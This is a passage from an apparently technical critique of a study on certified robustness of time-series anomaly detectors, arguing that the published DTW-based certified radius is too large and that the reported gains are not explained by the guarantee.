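This radius is too large. The proof puts all the movement outside the envelope on one reading, but an attacker can get further from the original for the same DTW distance by spreading the movement over many readings. The triangle inequality gives a valid radius, $e = r-R_{\text{env}}$. For 50 readings with $\Delta_i = 0.05$, $R_{\text{env}}$ is 0.35. With $r = 0.64$, the published formula gives 0.49 and the corrected one gives 0.29.

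The error affects the theorem as well as the proof, as a rising series shows. For 100 readings that rise by 1 at each step, with $w = 1$ and $r = 10.9$, the published radius is about 3.5. Suppose the series is moved one step earlier, the last value is repeated to fill the gap, and 0.1 is added to every reading. The DTW distance is only about 1.5, well within that radius, but the L2 distance is 10.94, outside the region where smoothing guarantees the decision.

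Both formulas give zero for the same windows, so the choice of formula doesn't change the published shares of windows with a guarantee. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets with $\sigma = 0.5$. The table shows six of the 24 detector-dataset combinations.

| Dataset and detector | F1 before smoothing | F1 after smoothing | Windows with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCR-1, DeepSVDDTS | 0.813 | 0.984 | 74.9% |
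| SMAP, COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51.1% |
| SWAN, TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 10.6% |
| MSL, COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 55.9% |
| Water, TimesNet | 0.778 | 0.550 | 99.1% |
| Credit card, COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.9% |

F1 rose in 13 combinations and fell in 11, by as much as 0.23, although Liu and colleagues describe the loss in clean performance as minimal. The share of windows with a guarantee is a poor measure of quality, because wrong decisions can be certified as well as right ones. In the last row, smoothing made the detector almost useless, yet nearly all its decisions are certified.

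Longer windows are harder to certify. On server data, the share of windows with a guarantee fell from 93% for windows of 10 readings to 41% for windows of 200. A window is certified only if $r$ exceeds $R_{\text{env}}$, which grows with the square root of the window's length if $\Delta_i$ stays about the same. More noise raises $r$, but the F1 score on the same server data fell from 0.624 with $\sigma = 0.5$ to 0.315 with $\sigma = 2$.

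Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with a DTW budget of 1.0. On UCR-1, F1 was 0.084 for the undefended detector, 0.761 for a conventional L2-certified version, and 0.948 for their DTW-certified version. Calculating a different radius doesn't change a detector's decisions, so the gain over the L2 version must come from other differences, such as using the median score or removing noise before scoring. Liu and colleagues instead credit the DTW guarantee. But the budget was several times the average published radius for COUTA on the datasets they attacked, so the guarantee did not cover most of these results.

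### Whether the guarantee covers the attack

Every series within the corrected DTW radius also lies within the L2 radius $r$, so the conversion adds no new series to the guarantee. This matters for the time shifts that motivated DTW. In the earlier example of a late pulse in the series 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, the DTW distance is zero, but the L2 distance is 7.1. With $w = 1$, $R_{\text{env}}$ is 8.7, so the series gets a DTW guarantee only if $r$ is larger than 8.7. With 1,000 noisy copies, an $r$ that large requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.5, compared with a pulse height of 5.

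Smoothing could cover reordered events more directly because it needs no gradient. A defender could add noise to the event times, sort the events, run the point-process model on each noisy copy and return the most common prediction for the next mark. With noise of 0.2 hours and 90% of the copies giving the same prediction, the radius would be 0.26 hours, enough to cover the 12-minute delay that moved the basket event past the purchase in the earlier shopping log.

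The noise would swap those two events in about 36% of the copies, because they are only 6 minutes apart. To reach 90% agreement, the model would have to predict the same mark for most copies in either order, even when the order is useful for the prediction. No radius would cover a false purchase added to the log or a purchase relabelled as a refund.
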